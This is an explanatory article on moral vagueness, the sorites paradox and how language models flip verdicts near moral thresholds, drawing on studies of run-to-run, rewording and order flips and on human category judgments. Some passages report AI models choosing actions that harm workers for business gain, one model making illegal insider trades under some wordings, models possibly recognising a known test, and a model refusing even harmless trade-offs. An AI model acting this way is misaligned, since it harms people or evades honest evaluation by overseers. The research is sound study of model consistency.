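# Moral vagueness and unstable AI verdicts near moral thresholds

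## What are moral vagueness and a flip near a threshold?

Moral vagueness is the vagueness of moral words such as "permissible", "justified" and "cruel". A vague word clearly applies to some cases, clearly fails to apply to others, and has borderline cases in between. Whether the word applies to a borderline case is unclear even to someone who knows all the other facts. "Bald" and "tall" are the standard examples outside ethics. Philosophers have studied those words for decades but have written much less about moral ones, although Aristotle warned in the *Nicomachean Ethics* against asking for more precision than the subject allows.

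Moral vagueness matters for language models because people now ask them moral questions, and a model does not always give the same answer twice. A *verdict* is a yes-or-no answer to whether an act is permissible or justified. A *flip* is a change of verdict between two askings when no moral difference between the cases supports the change. In the simplest kind of flip, the case is the same both times. Some flips are plain mistakes. Others occur on questions so finely balanced that it is hard to say what the right answer is, and these are less obviously mistakes.

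### One life against many

Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, starts from two intuitions that many people share: killing one person to save five is wrong, and killing one to save a billion is permissible. To some people, it seems vague whether killing one to save a thousand is permissible. These cases can be placed in a *graded series*, a list of cases alike except for one quantity that rises step by step. Here that quantity is the number saved, n, and everything else stays fixed: the victim is innocent and has not agreed to die, and the rescue is certain to work. The *threshold* of the series is the point, sharp or blurred, at which the correct verdict changes. A model's own verdicts can also have a threshold, which may be in a different place.

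A utilitarian who counts only lives says yes as soon as n passes one, and an absolutist about killing says no even at a billion, so neither finds a difficult middle in this series. The middle is difficult for someone who accepts both of the common intuitions, a position usually called threshold deontology. On this view, the rule against killing holds even when breaking it would do somewhat more good, but it is overridden once enough is at stake. Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, describes the legal philosopher Michael Moore's version, on which nobody may kill an innocent person to save two or three others, but a large enough number makes the killing permissible or even mandatory.

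The theory doesn't specify what number is "large enough", so cases in the middle are borderline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, the foremost difficulty for the view is explaining why the line should fall at a thousand lives and not at nine hundred or two thousand. The entry also reports Alexander's point that any exact line has an odd consequence. If the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, putting one more person in danger would make the killing that saves them all permissible.

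In *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, Anthony Ellis gives his own series of cases, in which terrorists threaten to kill their hostages unless the agent murders someone. The cases run from "Act 1", murdering one to save one, to "Act 400", murdering one to save 400. Suppose the change from wrong to right comes at Act 27. Ellis finds it hard to believe that learning more about the harm in that case would explain why. The most popular reply, he reports, is that no exact number of lives ends the prohibition, just as no exact number of hairs ends baldness. Ellis answers that a blurred boundary needs a justification as much as a sharp one does. Saying that the change happens "roughly between 50 and 60" is no less arbitrary than putting it at 57. Wide agreement among speakers fixes roughly where red shades into orange, but agreement cannot fix a moral boundary in this way, because a person must be able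 to judge the morality of his own group. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, a later paper on a related problem, also rejects the reply that such thresholds are merely vague.

This is a serious objection to threshold deontology, but a weaker one to the claim that "permissible" is vague. Someone who accepts the verdicts at both ends of the series still faces a stretch in the middle where neither verdict is clear, whether or not any theory can explain why the stretch lies there. However, the hesitation in the middle might come from a defect in the theory rather than from the vagueness of the word.

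### The sorites argument

Vague words give rise to a paradox, the sorites, named after the Greek for "heap" and usually credited to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. For the running example it goes like this:

1. It is not permissible to kill one person to save five.
2. For any number n from five upwards, if it is not permissible to kill one person to save n, then it is not permissible to kill one person to save n + 1.
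3. Therefore it is not permissible to kill one person to save a billion.

The second premise is an instance of *tolerance*, which means that very small changes in the quantity governing a vague word's use don't seem to affect whether the word applies. It seems incredible that one more life could turn a forbidden killing into a permitted one, so that 412 people are too few and 413 are enough, even though that life matters a great deal to the person living it.

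The argument is valid by ordinary logic. The first premise, that killing one to save five is impermissible, combines with the second to imply that killing one to save six is impermissible. Applying the second premise again gives the same result for seven, and after 999,999,995 steps in total, for a billion. Mathematical induction gives the conclusion without the individual steps. Yet the conclusion contradicts the upper intuition, that killing one to save a billion is permissible. The reasoning also works downwards. If killing one to save a billion is permissible, and one life fewer never makes the difference, then killing one to save five is permissible. Tolerance therefore seems to prove both that no number of lives saved is enough to justify killing one person and that five is enough. The second result would permit the surgeon in the well-known Transplant case to kill a healthy patient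 and give the organs to five dying ones.

Giving up the first premise is a poor way out because, as Asgeirsson notes in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, doing so as a general policy amounts to holding that the vague word applies to nothing. The remaining options are to accept the conclusion, to deny that the argument is valid (some logicians think that a long chain of individually good steps can make a bad argument) or to reject tolerance. Most theorists of vagueness reject tolerance, but they then face the line-drawing form of the puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised 2025). If killing to save five is impermissible and killing to save a billion is permissible, there must be a smallest number at which killing is permissible. Hence there is some n such that killing to save n is wrong and killing to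 save n + 1 is not, which seems to be the sharp line that nobody could believe in. Epistemicists accept the line and say that we cannot know where it is. Indeterminists say that no fact settles the borderline cases, and many of them add that there is a range of equally good ways to make the word precise, called *sharpenings*.

The paradox does not depend on killing or on large numbers. Constantinescu's *Moral Vagueness* begins with honesty. Abe has told three small lies in a fairly long life and is an honest man. If one more small lie never makes him dishonest, he is still honest after a million. A strict Kantian may answer that the first lie ends honesty, so Constantinescu adds a series about cruelty, which begins with a barely perceptible pinprick during an injection and rises by tiny steps to agony. A third series, from the philosopher Roy Sorensen, uses the word "wrong". It is wrong to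 draw 5,000 millilitres of blood from a person for tests, which is about all an adult has. If one millilitre less never makes the difference, it is also wrong to draw a single millilitre.

Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, constructs cases of moral vagueness from a morally relevant factor that comes in degrees, where some moral property depends on whether the factor passes a threshold and no precise degree seems to mark that threshold. One example is a choice between rescuing a friend and rescuing strangers. A person is permitted to rescue the friend over a few strangers but not over very many, and thirteen is a borderline number. Some moral theories do not allow such cases. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, mentions two. One is a utilitarianism that always requires the most pleasure, provided that it is never vague which outcome has the most. The other ranks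 acts as better or worse and does not use the concept "permissible".

### Other reasons for not knowing what to say

A person or a model may hesitate over a moral question for reasons other than vagueness, such as ambiguity. "Justified" can mean legally justified or morally justified, and if a question doesn't specify which, people who read it differently may give opposite answers. The asker can remove the ambiguity by saying which meaning is intended, but that meaning will still have borderline cases.

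Ignorance of ordinary facts is different again, as Williams illustrates with two cases in *Indeterminate Oughts*. You may have promised Mary at a party that you would vote for her, and you now prefer Fred. In the first case, you cannot remember whether you promised, and a recording of the evening would settle it. In the second, you remember exactly what you said, but you had drunk an amount that was neither clearly too much for a binding promise nor clearly little enough for one. A recording would not help, because you already know everything it could show. The running example excludes factual ignorance by stipulating the number saved and the success of the rescue.

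Doubt about which moral theory is true is harder to separate out, and Wen observes that it usually accompanies vagueness. The graded series helps a little. Someone torn between utilitarianism and absolutism has a reason to hesitate at five, a thousand and a billion alike, because the two theories disagree at every one of those numbers, whereas vagueness produces hesitation only in the middle. The test is not decisive, since someone who is sure that there is a threshold, but unsure whether the true theory puts it near fifty or near five thousand, will also hesitate only in the middle. Separating the two is even harder in a model, because its training text includes the writing of utilitarians, absolutists and people with no theory, any of which might explain a divided answer.

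### How one question gets two answers

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token, and at one it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose the question is whether one person may be killed to save fifty, and the model gives "yes" 55 percent and "no" 45 percent. At temperature one, it will answer "no" in about 45 percent of runs, even though the model and the question are the same each time. If the model reasons at length before it answers, the software also draws the tokens of that reasoning at random, so two runs can reason differently and reach different verdicts.

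Researchers who have access to the model's probabilities don't need to sample answers. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) adds up the probabilities of "Yes" and "Acceptable", with and without capitals, does the same for "No" and "Unacceptable", and subtracts the log of the second sum from the log of the first. A result of zero means an even split, and one means that yes is about 2.7 times as probable as no. Most moral questions in that study were far from an even split. On 59 percent of the benchmark examples, the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1. At that level, two independent draws disagree less than 18 percent of the time, compared with a maximum of 50 percent at an even split.

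The *response curve* describes this for a whole graded series: it is the probability that the model says yes, plotted against the quantity that varies. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the answers of ten models on a set of moral dilemmas. The horizontal axis there is how strongly the model favours the course with the better consequences, as measured separately on rating scales, but the same form suits the number of people saved:

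p(n) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(n − t)/s))

Here t is the number at which yes and no are equally probable, and s is the width of the transition. If t is 50 and s is 2, the model says yes to 40 less than 1 percent of the time and yes to 60 more than 99 percent of the time. If s is 10, the figures are 27 and 73 percent. A wide curve does not by itself show that the model is responding sensibly to a blurred boundary. Each answer is still a flat yes or no, and the person who receives it has no sign that another run might have gone the other way.

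### Three kinds of flip

A *run-to-run flip* occurs when a model gives different verdicts on the same question, worded identically, in separate sessions. A session is one conversation, and the model can see its earlier answers within it, so asking again in a new session prevents the first answer from influencing the second. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models who was to blame in 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. They put each conflict to each model three times and report self-disagreement of 4 to 13 percent. The models chose among five allocations of blame, which leaves more room for disagreement than a yes or no.

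A *rewording flip* is a change in the verdict when the case stays the same and only its description changes. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold the conflicts from a different point of view, 24.3 percent of the verdicts changed. Some of those would have changed on a second run even without rewording, so a rewording rate is hard to interpret without the run-to-run rate. Huang's model of the curve has a separate term for the effect of wording, which shifts the whole curve to one side. If a new phrasing moves the even point in the example from 50 to 60, with s = 10, the chance of a yes at 50 falls from 50 percent to 27 percent.

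An *order reversal* is a pair of verdicts at two places in the series, such as yes to killing one to save forty and no to killing one to save sixty. The cases differ morally, but the difference should make yes easier at sixty, so it cannot support the change to no, and the pair counts as a flip. Chance can produce an order reversal even when the response curve rises all the way. With s = 10, independent runs at forty and sixty give this pattern about 7 percent of the time, and with s = 2 about once in 22,000 pairs of runs. If the curve instead dipped somewhere as n grows, the model would be less likely to approve the killing when it saves more people, and averaging over many runs would not remove the dip.

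Order reversals violate *monotonicity*, the requirement that if a benefit of a given size justifies a harm, any larger benefit also justifies it, all else equal. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) applies this requirement to the verdicts of AI agents. As the stakes rise along one dimension, a model may keep its verdict throughout or change it at some threshold, but "it may not oscillate". The paper restricts the test to a single dimension so that nobody has to decide how to trade one value against another, and it presents monotonicity as a requirement that can be checked without choosing a moral theory. The running example supports this, since the verdicts of the utilitarian, the threshold deontologist and the absolutist, who always says no, all satisfy monotonicity.

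Monotonicity does not cover a model that says yes to forty on Monday and no to forty on Tuesday. The model has still contradicted itself, and someone who relied on the first answer would have grounds to complain. But if forty is a borderline case, it is hard to say which answer was wrong. Which of these flips, if any, does vagueness excuse?

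## When do language models reverse their moral verdicts?

If vagueness explains why models reverse their verdicts, a model should do so often near its threshold and rarely far from it. The direct test is to vary a case in graded steps and run the model many times at each step. Much of the evidence comes instead from large collections of unrelated cases, which don't vary along a single quantity, so researchers can only look at which cases flip. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* cites studies, including Scherrer and colleagues' (2023) survey of an earlier generation of models, that found verdicts on moral dilemmas usually vary from sample to sample.

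### Flips gather where the model is already divided

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of Reddit conflicts uses the largest of these collections. They had one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write up to eleven altered versions of each of 2,939 conflicts, nearly 30,000 in all. Three kinds of alteration changed only trivial details, two changed the point of view, and six added a remark that might sway a judge, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then gave 129,156 verdicts on the altered versions. The trivial edits changed 7.5 percent of verdicts. The models gave inconsistent verdicts on an average of 8.3 percent of the unaltered conflicts when they judged them more than once, so the trivial edits had no detectable effect of their own.

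To see whether a model's indecision on the original text predicts its later flips, the researchers took 200 conflicts at random and put each one to each model 15 times. They summarised the 15 answers as normalized entropy:

NE = −(1 / log K) Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here K = 5 is the number of possible verdicts, and pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k. The result is 0 when all runs agree and 1 when they are spread evenly over the five verdicts. If one run in fifteen differs from the rest, the result is 0.15, and an eight-to-seven split between two verdicts gives 0.43. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.043 and DeepSeek 0.157, so on most conflicts each model's verdict barely changed between runs.

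Entropy predicted flips, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.71 depending on the model, according to the paper's abstract. A stricter test in the body of the paper gives 0.23 to 0.49, which is the safer range to rely on. For that test, the researchers computed entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1, so that one odd answer could not raise both figures at once. Their fitted curves put the chance of a flip at 15 to 25 percent when entropy is about 0.05, and at 35 to 55 percent when it is 0.4.

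This is expected if borderline cases cause flips, but it is also expected from almost any other cause of indecision. When a model puts 55 percent on one verdict and 45 percent on another, a small shift in those probabilities can change its most probable answer, whether the near-even split comes from vagueness, missing facts or two ways of reading the story.

Verdicts that no one was at fault flipped most often, changing in 54.0 percent of the altered versions (another passage of the paper gives 30.2 percent), compared with 8.9 percent for verdicts that the other party was at fault. In one conflict, a man's girlfriend, who gets severe anxiety from caffeine, asked him for a cup of Earl Grey, and he questioned whether she should have it. Three of the four models blamed nobody. Replacing the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" was enough to make all three blame him.

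Van Nuenen and Sachdeva take the fragility of the no-fault verdict as a sign of real moral ambiguity. That is plausible for the tea case, but base rates probably contribute. More than half of the original verdicts blamed the other party, and most flips went in that direction. When a verdict is rare, a larger share of the cases that receive it do so by chance, and those cases tend to move back towards the common verdict when the model is asked again.

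Verdicts also changed with the format of the question. On a subset of 1,200 texts, the researchers asked for the verdict first, asked for the explanation first, or moved the instructions into the system message, where a developer sets the model's task. Verdicts agreed across these formats 67.6 percent of the time. The subset contains equal numbers of four verdict types, so the types that change most easily are overrepresented, and agreement would probably be higher for an ordinary mix of conflicts. When the models received the story without instructions, they gave no verdict on 21 percent of the unaltered texts. That share may be too high, because the program that sorted the answers labeled them as no verdict more often than human raters did.

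In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an earlier experiment in which a model decides whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. An even smaller change of format, relabelling the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", changed the models' preferences and often reversed them. Yet the models stayed accurate across the same prompt changes when the scenario involved no conflict of values. These were older models, such as LLaMa2-7B-chat, but the pattern matches the Reddit study, in which irrelevant changes also had the most effect when moral considerations conflicted.

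### What three samples can show

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five newer models on 100 scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboos and current policy disputes. Each model answered every scenario three times in an instant mode and three times in a thinking mode, where it reasons before it answers. The majority verdicts in the two modes differed 1 percent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 percent for GPT-5.5, 8 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 percent for Qwen3.5-397B.

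These figures measure the effect of thinking, not how often verdicts flip between runs. For repeated runs in the same mode, Madur reports that the verdict varied on between 0 and 7 of the 100 scenarios. Three runs are a weak test of stability, however. A model that answers yes 90 percent of the time gives three matching answers 73 percent of the time, and an evenly split model does so 25 percent of the time. For an evenly split model, two majority verdicts of three runs each would differ half the time even if thinking had no effect.

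Madur ran Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen at temperature zero. At that setting, a model that answers directly and gives "yes" a 51 percent probability will say yes nearly every time, just as it would at 99 percent. Three matching answers from these models therefore show whether the probability of "yes" is above or below 50 percent, but very little about how close it is to 50 percent.

Disagreement between models is a better guide to which cases are hard. In instant mode, all five models agreed on 79 scenarios, including the standard trolley case, where they approved of diverting the trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The other 21 included footbridge cases (pushing someone into a trolley's path), torture to find a ticking bomb, and editing the genes of embryos. On these 21, an average of 5.4 of the 10 pairs of models agreed. Thinking raised the average to 6.7, but Madur regards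 this gain as only suggestive because it would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

More reasoning doesn't reliably make verdicts more stable. Claude's 1 percent is weak evidence either way, because Claude averaged only 33 tokens of reasoning per answer, against 2,639 for Qwen. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models and found that 19.4 percent of their verdicts changed with the format of the question. When the models' written reasoning included a check or a reconsideration in all three formats, the verdicts agreed only 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent when it included neither in any format. Hard cases probably cause both the checking and the disagreement. Huang also found that a Claude Haiku model became more decisive but, in relative terms, no less sensitive to wording.

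### Models that may have no threshold in range

None of these collections has a quantity that rises step by step, so none of them can locate a threshold. An informal experiment posted online varied such a quantity for the vague word "heap", recording models' probabilities of "yes" and "no" for piles of between one grain and 100 million. With a few worked examples in the prompt, most of the models produced an S-shaped curve. The exception was Llama-3-8B, whose curve stayed between about 0.35 and 0.55 over almost the whole range. The experimenter thought this the most honest response to a vague word, but a competent speaker has no doubt that one grain is not a heap. If a model is equally unsure about one grain and 100 million, its uncertainty isn't specific to borderline cases.

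In moral cases, a curve can also be flat because the model never changes its answer. *MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) puts models in the role of a manager who must choose between an option that meets a business goal but harms people and a safer one that falls short of the goal. In one scenario, the more productive way of running a farm causes minor injuries to its workers. The researchers varied the share of people harmed (5 or 15 percent) and the size of the operational gain (10 or 50 percent).

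Every model avoided the harmful course more often when it harmed more people. When the gain was larger, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Qwen models chose the harmful course more often, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed their choices. Sonnet 4 avoided harm in 96 percent of all scenarios and GPT-5 in about 88 percent. These two models may have had no threshold within the tested range around which their verdicts would flip.

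Their insensitivity to the size of the gain could reflect a reasonable principle that no gain in efficiency justifies injuring workers. But the benchmark has a control set in which the harmful option damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, and Sonnet 4 accepted that damage in only 13 percent of cases. This looks more like a general reluctance to choose any option described as harmful than a principle about injuring people. Testing only two levels of benefit also would not reveal a threshold at a gain of 500 percent, or at a benefit measured in lives.

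Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, come closer to the running example because they varied the number of lives. They built nine dilemmas in which an act saves some people and sacrifices others, and tested each at seven ratios of lives saved to lives lost, from 1:10 to 10:1. When six models read the dilemmas as text, how often they chose to act followed an S-shaped curve for most of them as the ratio rose. LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act in about 10 percent of cases at 1:10 and 60 percent at 10:1. When the same model received the dilemma as a picture containing the text, its rate stayed between 30 and 35 percent at every ratio, so the number of lives had little effect on its choices.

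The researchers ran every model at temperature zero and calculated the rates over many different scenes, so these curves don't show how often a model reverses its verdict on the same scene from run to run. A rate of 60 percent could mean that the model's verdict on each scene would vary between runs, or that it consistently approves of acting in six scenes out of ten and consistently rejects it in the rest. A person who asks about one scene twice could get different verdicts in the first case but would get the same verdict in the second.

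*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) did repeat each question. Six models decided, on a user's behalf, whether to accept a painful electric shock for money, with five runs at temperature one for each combination of payment and pain level. Most had a sharp boundary between refusing and accepting and did not switch back after crossing it, although Gemini and Mixtral were exceptions. The location of the boundary varied considerably between models. Five runs can only show probabilities in steps of 20 percentage points, so a boundary that looks sharp may include a narrow range where answers vary between runs. Unlike in the running example, the user who suffers the pain also gets the money.

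### A hundred runs at every step

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (September 2026) contains a much closer approximation to the direct test. The researchers wrote three dilemmas for AI agents, each with one quantity that rises through five levels:

| Dilemma | The agent's choice | What rises |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical leak | Intervene without the required approval, or wait | Harm from the leak, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school |
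| Smart-home service | Recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, or not | Price, from a trivial fee to half of the customer's monthly pension |
| Financial service | Answer a question about data policy directly, or only link to the policy | Sensitivity of the data, from name and email to medical records |

Each level had five wordings, and each wording was run 100 times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 2,500 runs per model for each dilemma. The study tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents chose actions rather than judging what was permissible, so their choices stand in for verdicts. None of the three dilemmas involves killing one person to save n others.

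The researchers measured monotonicity by dividing the net change in the response rate from the first level to the last by the total movement along the way, with a correction for chance. If the rate goes from 20 percent to 40, 60, 50 and then 80, the net change is 60 points and the total movement is 80, so the uncorrected score is 0.75. A curve that never reverses direction scores 1, as does a flat one. Of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma, 22 scored at least 0.9.

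So the average curves rarely reversed direction. Some had a clear threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, recommended the upgrade in 96 percent of runs at the lowest price and in 2 percent at the highest. GPT-5.4's curve did reverse. The model recommended the upgrade less and less often up to the fourth price, then more often at the fifth, which would take half of the customer's pension. Vagueness can't easily explain that, because a higher price should not make the sale easier to justify, even if the point at which a price becomes too high is blurred.

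In the financial dilemma, the trouble was indecision. The paper's score for decisiveness is

D = 1 − 4 × (average of p(1 − p) over the five levels)

where p is the response rate at a level. A model that always makes the same choice scores 1, and one that splits evenly at every level scores 0. Six of the nine models scored below 0.20, and their curves stayed near 50 percent from names and emails all the way up to medical records.

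A vague boundary would normally produce divided verdicts only near the threshold. A model with rates of 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100 percent, for example, has a single borderline level and would score 0.8. Scores below 0.20 require division at nearly every level, much like Llama-3-8B's uncertainty about heaps of every size. All five levels may fall within one wide borderline region, but Claude disclosed the policy in almost every run and Kimi K2.6 withheld it in 85 to 90 percent, so the dilemma did not produce divided verdicts in every model. The scores also use rates averaged over the five wordings. A model that always answers yes to two wordings and no to the other three would average 40 percent and look undecided, even though its answer to each wording never changes.

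Wording had very large effects. At one level of one dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6's response rate differed by 99 percentage points between two wordings that described the same facts. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one case. In the running example, a gap like Claude's would mean that the model approved killing one person to save fifty in nearly every run under one wording and in almost none under the other.

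This is hard to reconcile with Madur's finding that every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios. The choice of cases may explain much of the difference. Many of Madur's scenarios are classics that almost certainly appeared in the models' training data, and a model far from its threshold can give the same verdict when the wording changes. The agent dilemmas were new, and the researchers designed them so that both choices were defensible.

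An additional experiment in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* fits that explanation. It used a published scenario in which an AI trader can profit from illegal inside information. Llama 3.3 never made the illegal trade under some company names but made it in 88.7 percent of runs under others. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never made it under any wording. Those three models may have been firmly disposed against insider trading, or they may have recognised a well-known test, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Even at a temperature of zero, violation rates varied by 3 to 10 percentage points between batches of 300 runs.

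The researchers offer two explanations of the instability and do not choose between them. A model may have an underlying policy that competing aims and surface details obscure, in which case it has a threshold and the flips are errors around it. Alternatively, the model may have no policy independent of wording. Each way of describing the case would then have its own threshold, and the model would have no threshold apart from these.

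## Do people also reverse themselves on borderline cases?

People also change their answers about borderline cases when asked the same question twice. Psychologists have measured this mostly with ordinary nouns, where little is at stake and participants plainly know the words. If competent speakers change their answers about whether bookends are furniture, a reversal does not by itself show that a speaker or a model has failed to understand a vague word.

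### The same question a month later

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 Princeton students whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category (for example, whether an apple is a fruit), and asked them again about a month later. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category. The first group changed 12 percent of their answers, mainly on items rated in the middle of the typicality scale. They were consistent about chairs, which are clearly furniture, and cucumbers, which clearly are not, but often changed their minds about items like bookends.

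In a replication led by the psychologist James Hampton, 60 Chicago students classified 192 items and repeated the task three to four weeks later. They changed 10 percent of their answers overall, and about 18 percent for items in the middle of the typicality scale. Hampton's team suspected that the question was underspecified, since a television might count as furniture for someone designing a living room but not for someone planning the electrical outlets. So they told some participants what the classification was for, such as a tax rule or a store's database. These participants changed their answers about as often as the rest.

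In the same data, people agreed with themselves much more than with each other. For items in the middle of the scale, up to about 35 percent of answers went against the majority. If each answer were a random draw from the group's mix of opinions, a person's two answers would differ 2 × 0.35 × 0.65, or about 46 percent, of the time. They actually differed 18 percent of the time, which is roughly what we would expect if a person gave their usual answer nine times in ten. Participants may have remembered their first answers, although the researchers told them to judge afresh.

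In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, Verheyen, White and Égré had sixty students in Leuven classify 132 items, mostly borderline cases, twice, about a month apart. The students changed 16 percent of their answers for established categories such as sports, and 19 percent for improvised ones such as things you rescue from a burning house, including changes to or from "unknown". Only eight items, among them goldfish, tennis and hammers, got the same answer from every student both times, and all eight were clear members of their categories. No clear non-member did, so some of the changes were probably slips unrelated to vagueness.

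Researchers usually explain such changes by a shift in how much a person requires before applying the word. Verheyen and his co-authors tested whether people also change which criteria they use. For example, a person might count chess as a sport when they require competition, but not when they require physical effort. The researchers used a statistical model to sort the students into two groups for each category, according to which items they accepted. Between sessions, 73 percent of the students changed group for at least one of the six categories. Within any single category, though, only 12 to 28 percent of those who changed an answer also changed group. The researchers chose categories for which they already knew that people use different criteria, so the effect is probably smaller in other categories.

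Both kinds of shift could occur when someone judges whether it is permissible to kill one person to save fifty. On Monday they might require that the killing save at least forty lives, and on Tuesday at least sixty, and so reverse their verdict. Or they might count lives on Monday and consider the victim's rights on Tuesday, which looks more like wavering between moral theories than applying one vague standard inconsistently.

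### A fixed line and a moving one

If "tall" had a single threshold that everyone knew and applied, the probability of calling a man tall would jump from zero to one at that height. People's actual answers follow an S-shaped curve. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of McCloskey and Glucksberg's items and found that the share of participants who accepted an item as a category member rose along such a curve as its typicality increased. Exceptions included whales, which participants accepted as fish less often than their typicality predicted.

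A moving threshold produces the S shape even if every individual judgment uses an exact line. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the threshold for "tall" varies from one judgment to the next, following a normal distribution with a mean of 180 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. A man of height h counts as tall whenever he exceeds the threshold T in force at that moment, so

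P("tall") = P(T < h) = Φ((h − 180)/5)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A man of 170 cm gets the answer "tall" 2 percent of the time, a man of 180 cm 50 percent and a man of 190 cm 98 percent. If two judgments of the same man are independent, the chance that they differ is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of "tall". That chance is 50 percent at 180 cm, 27 percent at 185 cm and 4 percent at 190 cm. Flips therefore cluster around the middle of the curve, as they did for bookends.

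The same curve could come from a hundred people with different fixed thresholds or from one person whose threshold changes from day to day. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) allows for both, and the repeat experiments suggest that differences between people account for more of the variation. Repeated runs of one model resemble one person answering many times, so they should be compared with how often individuals change their answers.

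The yes-or-no format may cause some of the changes. Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, showed 149 students a series of pictures in which a circle moved closer to a square, and asked how far they agreed with a contradictory description, such as "The circle both is and isn't near the square". About half of the students agreed most strongly somewhere in the middle of the series, and most gave at least one picture a 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. Someone who is inclined to say both things but has to pick one could easily pick the other next time without changing their view of the case.

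### Switching from blue to green

In the experiments with nouns, weeks passed between the two answers. The philosopher Diana Raffman and two psychologists produced reversals within seconds, according to *Out of the blue*, U of T Mississauga's report of a lecture she gave. Participants saw a series of coloured patches running from clear blue to clear green, one at a time, and classified each as blue, green or borderline. As soon as a participant switched from "blue" to "green", the experimenters showed the preceding patch again. Participants now called it green, though they had called it blue a few seconds earlier.

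Raffman calls this pattern hysteresis, a system's tendency to stay in a state once it has entered it. Suppose a participant switches to "green" at patch 18 and, on the way back, keeps saying "green" as far as patch 13. Patches 13 to 17 have then received both answers, depending on the direction. Raffman thinks this is how speakers stop saying "blue" without drawing an unjustified line. The participant never treats patch 17 as blue and patch 18 as green at the same time, because once they call 18 green, they would call 17 green too. She offers this as a solution to the forced march, a version of the sorites in which a speaker must judge every case in turn.

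Other experiments have found the opposite effect. Paul Égré, Vincent de Gardelle and David Ripley (2013) looked for hysteresis in colour series, but found that participants who started from one colour tended to switch to the other sooner, whereas hysteresis would have made them switch later. The researchers call this enhanced contrast. Hampton, Estes and Simmons, in *Comparison and Contrast in Perceptual Categorization*, found a related effect with pairs of colours, in which people classified one colour in contrast to the other. This effect also appeared with pictures of everyday things, and was not just an illusion of colour perception.

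These results make it doubtful that speakers generally avoid drawing a line through hysteresis, since in some tasks they switch early. But in both patterns, the answer to a middle case depends on what came before it. With hysteresis, a person working up from five lives might first approve of the killing at 600, then keep approving down to 300 on the way back from a billion. With enhanced contrast, the same person might first approve at 300 on the way up and stop approving at 600 on the way down. Either way, the person gives two different verdicts at 400, and anyone who knew the order of the questions could predict which verdict came when.

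### Many permissible stopping places

On Raffman's theory in *Unruly Words* (2014), such variation is not a mistake. As Åkerman explains in *Review of Diana Raffman, Unruly Words*, the theory gives a vague word many *ranges of application* even when the context is completely fixed. Each range is a set of cases to which a speaker can competently apply the word. In a series of thirty patches from blue to green, one speaker may stop saying "blue" after patch 14 and another after patch 17, and the first may stop after patch 16 the next day. All three stopping places are equally correct. But a speaker has to stop somewhere, and calling patch 30 blue is a mistake.

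This multiple range theory rejects the tolerance premise of the sorites because every range has a last patch, which makes the premise false on every range. According to Raffman, people still find the premise convincing because they confuse the claim that stopping at a particular patch is arbitrary with the claim that it is impermissible. Stopping at any particular patch is arbitrary, but it doesn't follow that stopping there is impermissible, and the paradox depends on its being impermissible.

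One objection is that the theory replaces one sharp boundary with many, since each range ends at an exact patch. Raffman replies that a boundary is sharp only if it is the one division that all speakers must respect, and no speaker has to stop where a given range ends. She adds that the phrase "range of application of 'blue'" has many ranges of application too, and so on without end, so there is no exact list of permissible stopping places either.

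The reply answers the charge that the theory contains a hidden line, but Åkerman raises a further difficulty. If a patch falls inside some ranges and outside others, "this patch is blue" is true relative to the ranges that include it and false relative to the rest. Nothing selects one range, so the sentence has no single truth value, although Raffman wanted to keep ordinary truth and falsity. For colours, this is mainly a problem for logicians. In the running example, the theory would make "it is permissible to kill one person to save 400" true on some ranges and false on others, but someone facing that decision must either kill or not.

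### Repeated moral judgments

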